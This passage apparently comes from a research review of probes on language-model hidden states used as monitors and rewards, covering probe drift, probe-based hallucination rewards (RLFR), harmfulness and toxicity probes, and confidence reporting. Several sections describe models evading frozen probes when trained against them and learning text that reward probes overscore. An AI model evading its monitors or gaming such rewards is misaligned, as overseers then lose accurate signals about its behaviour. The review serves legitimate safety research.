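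The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes for unsafe requests. One of the fine-tuning runs taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may explain part of the difference. None of the probes was designed to predict whether an answer was right, so we don't know how much a correctness probe would lose.

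Most of the information that seemed lost was still in the hidden states. In 42 tests, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also used unlabeled text to fit linear maps from the updated model's states back to the original's. The best maps restored the harmfulness probes to an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes drifted faster, falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with an added constant restored them in all nine cases, but a rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. Another way to limit drift is to describe each hidden state by its distance from the states of reference texts. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes built this way lost at most 1.2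 points on average in Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning on refusals, while standard probes became unreliable.

Refitting a probe doesn't always recover all of its original separation between classes. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined fine-tuning runs that unintentionally weakened refusals. At the last token before the reply, a frozen probe kept 38% of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests, and a refitted probe kept 67%. At the end of the request itself, the frozen probe kept all of its separation, so generalizing from either position to the other would have been wrong.

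Evidence on whether probes still work after reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model trained with a coding reward gradually became harder to probe for information in its context. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe's fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) left models trained with reinforcement learning out of its main experiments because their hidden states had barely changed. The cosine between a prompt's states before and after training was at least 0.9998, an angle of about one degree or less. A probe may therefore still work after reinforcement learning only because training barely changed the model.

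### Rewarding corrections and retractions

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). The team works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result.

The prompts came from LongFact++, the dataset that Obeso and colleagues built for their entity probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, picked out about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and checked each one twice with web search. It marked 65% as supported, 23% as unsupported and the rest as lacking enough information. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or retract the unsupported claims. The team trained four probes on these labels:

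| Probe | What it predicts | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Finds claims |
| Classification | Whether a claim is hallucinated | Flags claims |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error | Reward |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right part of the claim | Reward |

None of these probes is linear. The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other three use attention to combine hidden states from many tokens.

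Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model in training, called the student, answers a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer. The first two probes use the copy's hidden states to flag claims with a hallucination score of at least 0.7.
3. In a separate context, the student sees a flagged claim and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. It then writes a short passage that carries out the choice. It makes 32 attempts for each claim.
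4. The frozen copy reads the attempts, and the correction or retraction probe scores them.
5. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

Because the probes read a frozen copy of the model, the reward depends only on the text. Changes to the student's hidden states affect the reward only if they change the words. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web article about the paper, notes that no gradient flows through the probes. The student can still learn to write text that the frozen copy's probes score too highly.

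The team set some of the reward rules by hand. Before training, only 15% of Gemma's graded corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing. A model rewarded equally for both would probably learn to retract everything. The team therefore multiplied retraction rewards by 0.65 and adjusted them further during training, aiming for a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions. Gemma also judged whether each attempt was readable and specific, and unreadable attempts received a reward of −0.2.

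Maintaining a claim always earned 0, while a readable, specific correction earned at least 0.1 and a retraction at least 0.065. So when the probe flagged a true claim by mistake, the student earned more by abandoning the claim than by maintaining it. The correction and retraction probes' scores in these cases are also hard to trust, because those probes were trained only on attempts to repair unsupported claims.

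### What the 58% includes

The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations, measured on 999 held-out prompts, comes from running the trained model together with the probes. The probes flag claims as the model writes and choose the best of 32 attempts to repair each one. The model then inserts the correction or retraction into its answer and continues.

| Source of the reduction | Points |
|---|---|
| The trained model writes fewer hallucinations by itself | 10 |
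| The answer contains fewer hallucinations after repairs appear in it | 35 |
| Repairs resolve flagged claims, minus any harm they do | 13 |

Without the probes, the trained model would keep only the 10 points. That part is still interesting because training rewarded the student for its repairs, not for the original answers. The student's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

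Much of the 35 points comes from showing the model its own repairs, which also helps untrained Gemma. With the same probes and inserted repairs, untrained Gemma hallucinated about 31% less, and 25 of those points came from better text later in the answer. So roughly half of the headline reduction was available without reinforcement learning. The 13 points also count retractions, which leave the false claim in the answer and withdraw it afterward.

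The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. When it was used with the trained model and inserted repairs, its precision was 0.85 (85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated) and its recall was 0.56 (it flagged 56% of hallucinated claims). For every 100 hallucinations, it would miss 44 and wrongly flag about 10 other claims. Of the hallucinations it caught, the model fixed 22% and correctly retracted 36%.

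The team didn't tune the 0.7 cut-off. A lower one would have caught more hallucinations and raised more false alarms. The probe also worked under harder conditions in use than on the validation data, where it read the original model's states and Gemini had marked where each claim began and ended. In use, it read the trained model's states and relied on the localization probe to find the claims.

Missed errors affect training as well as monitoring, because the student practises only on flagged claims. If the classification probe mostly measures recall, as Cheang and colleagues' detectors seemed to, it would often miss errors like "Obama was born in Chicago", and the student would get little practice at correcting them. The correction probe could similarly give a high score to a wrong correction that Gemma strongly associates with the subject. Prasad and colleagues don't report separate results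 for confident errors.

### Costs, side effects and the shared grader

Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards from Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps. Computing the probe rewards cost $3,818, about 90 times less. Goodfire gives a different figure, roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps.

The comparison covers only the rewards, not the labels that the probes were trained on. Gemini checked the claims in batches of ten, so checking 5 million claims twice took about a million requests. It also graded about 660,000 repairs. The saving is therefore greatest for someone who reuses the same probes in many training runs.

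The team also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's hidden states. They had the probes choose the best of 32 repairs, first using the frozen copy's states and then the trained model's. The model fixed or retracted almost the same shares of claims in both cases. Goodfire interprets this as evidence that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations.

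That goes beyond what the test can show. It used a single training run, and the reward didn't favor changing the student's representations, since the probes never read them during training. The result is mainly evidence that the representations drifted little. The hidden states may not have moved much in 360 steps with a low learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The side effects on ordinary abilities were mostly small. Among the ten benchmarks, MMLU fell the most, from 69.2 to 67.2. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers from the original and trained models, it preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. However, some answers became incoherent after many or severe repairs.

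A more serious limitation is that Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the final results, with the same prompts and tools. Gemini may tend to reject true claims that are hard to find online, a risk that also applied to Obeso and colleagues' labels. If so, the student would learn to withdraw such claims, and Gemini would count the result as fewer hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand and tried to find errors in them, which makes a large bias less likely, but a different grader would have made the test more independent.

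### Frozen and refitted harmfulness probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a more direct use of probes, in which the training signal comes from the hidden states of the model being trained. It compared fixed probes with probes updated as the model changed. Training against fixed probes was easy to exploit. Training against updated probes substantially reduced harmful responses and improved honesty, while the models stayed about as useful.

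*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a conference abstract that seems to describe an earlier stage of the same work, gives more detail on harmfulness. The models had lost the ability to refuse or never had it. With a frozen probe, the models remained useful but their responses stayed largely harmful, although a new linear probe could still detect the harmfulness. Either updating the probe from its current weights or retraining it from scratch at every step substantially reduced harmful responses. The models rarely refused outright and instead reinterpreted harmful requests as harmless ones or changed the subject.

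The failure of frozen probes here is consistent with RLFR. In the harmfulness experiments, training could change the hidden states the frozen probe read, whereas RLFR also froze the model its probes read. More generally, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites earlier studies in which training against a detector sometimes led to evasion instead of better behaviour.

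A confabulation probe may be harder to refit than a probe for harmful text, because what the model knows can change during training, and someone then has to grade new answers. Harmful texts remain harmful as the model changes, so they don't need new labels.

### Toxicity with and without a gradient through the probe

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* compared two ways of training a version of Gemma 3 1B without alignment training using linear probes. In the preference method, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment. The probe chose the least toxic reply as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, and training made the first more likely relative to the second. In the comparison run, a text classifier chose the replies instead. In the penalty method, the model trained on toxic comments with the probe's score added to the loss, and the comparison run had no penalty.

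The researchers then measured the AUROC of the probe used in training, of other probes trained beforehand, and of new probes trained afterwards:

| Training | Toxic replies | Probe used in training | Other old probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
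| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model's replies were toxic about 22 or 23% of the time. Preference training clearly reduced that rate. Training on toxic comments raised it, and the penalty made the increase only slightly smaller. The rates come from 100 prompts and a single training run per method, so the penalty's 3-point effect could be due to chance.

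The paper suggests that preference training with probes preserves the probes' accuracy because the model has to keep the features that the probes use. This explanation is doubtful because the model receives neither the probe's score nor the classifier's; the preference loss contains only the probabilities of the two replies. The higher AUROCs could also come from noise or from differences between the replies that the probes and the classifier chose.

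The penalty runs fit the optimisation-pressure explanation better. With a single probe, the penalty lowered that probe's AUROC to 0.942, from 0.974 in the comparison run, while a new probe did slightly better than before. We would expect this if the model moved away from one direction without losing the information. The researchers also think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores without changing their order. If so, moving the cut-off would restore much of the probe's accuracy.

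### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

A probe's score can also serve as a target for what the model says about itself, so that the model learns to report the score rather than raise it. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli (2026) did this with eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Cacioli used a linear probe on each model's hidden states to produce a confidence target for each answer, then trained LoRA adapters to make the model state that confidence.

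Before training, the models' stated confidence averaged about 95 to 99%, while the probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the eight models. After training, models with 7 to 32 billion parameters recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's ability to do this. At 70 billion parameters, two-stage training closed 66% of the gap, measured from the probabilities the model assigned to different confidence values. The calibration error reached 0.042 only after a further correction of the scores.

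Cacioli concludes that the models already had the information but did not express it in words. In Cacioli's test, swapping hidden states at the position where the model states its confidence moved the confidence signal in both directions, while swapping them in the middle of the question had no effect. The test locates the signal well, but the judgement of reliability could have come from a probe trained on graded answers rather than from the original model.

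*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* provides a stronger comparison because it also trained models on other confidence targets. Here are the expected calibration errors for Qwen3 14B. All training and recalibration used TriviaQA, and the last column averages three other sets of factual questions.

| Stated confidence | TriviaQA | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Original model, recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.274 |
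| Trained on the share of sampled answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Trained on the probe's score for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Trained on the probe's average score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

On TriviaQA, recalibrating the original model's stated confidence with graded answers worked about as well as training on the probe. But on new datasets, the recalibrated confidence was off by more than twice as much as that of the model trained on the probe. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can do more than correct the model's stated confidence.

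Training on the probe's scores also worked better than training on the model's actual success rate, although the success rate was a more accurate label. When the researchers rearranged the success rates to follow the probe's ranking, the error on the other sets fell from 0.228 to 0.145. Rearranging the probe's scores to follow the success rate's ranking didn't help. They suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking more easily because it comes from the model's own hidden states, whereas some of the variation in success rates isn't reflected in those states.

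The trained model inherits the probe's failure to detect consistent errors. In a multiple-choice version, the probe gave an average score of 0.67 to wrong answers that stayed the same however the researchers ordered the options. The other confidence measures, including the trained model's, ranged from 0.65 to 0.89.

### Conditions that helped

Reading the reward from a frozen model prevents drift and direct manipulation of the hidden states. But the trainer has to run a second copy of the model, and the student may still produce new kinds of text that the probe's training data didn't cover. The main comparisons in RLFR don't include a run with rewards read from the student, so they don't show how much the frozen copy contributed.

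Limiting how far the model moves reduces the damage from a faulty reward. Trainers often subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities have changed. The best possible model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose a wrong correction starts with a probability of 1% and the probe scores it 0.9, while an honest retraction has the other 99% and scores 0.6. The wrong correction's probability rises to 17% with β = 0.1 and to 80% with β = 0.05. A stronger limit slows the mistake but doesn't remove it, and it slows useful changes too. RLFR used such a limit but reset the comparison model to the current student every 192 steps, which let the student move further in total. The KL limit in the harmfulness experiments wasn't enough to make a frozen probe reliable.

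Refitting worked in those experiments and recovered most of the loss in Duan's tests of ordinary drift. A linear map fitted on unlabelled text may be enough for drift alone. It is less reassuring under optimisation pressure, because it only makes the old probe usable on the new states, and fitting it doesn't test whether the probe's scores still match the behaviour.

That check needs new labels from outside the model. With the frozen harmfulness probe, the training score looked good, and only a separate judge's evaluation of the responses revealed the failure. For hallucinations, human fact-checkers or a search-equipped model not involved in training the probes could grade a sample of answers from before and after training. The sample should include confident errors as a separate group, because the overall error rate could fall without any progress on them.
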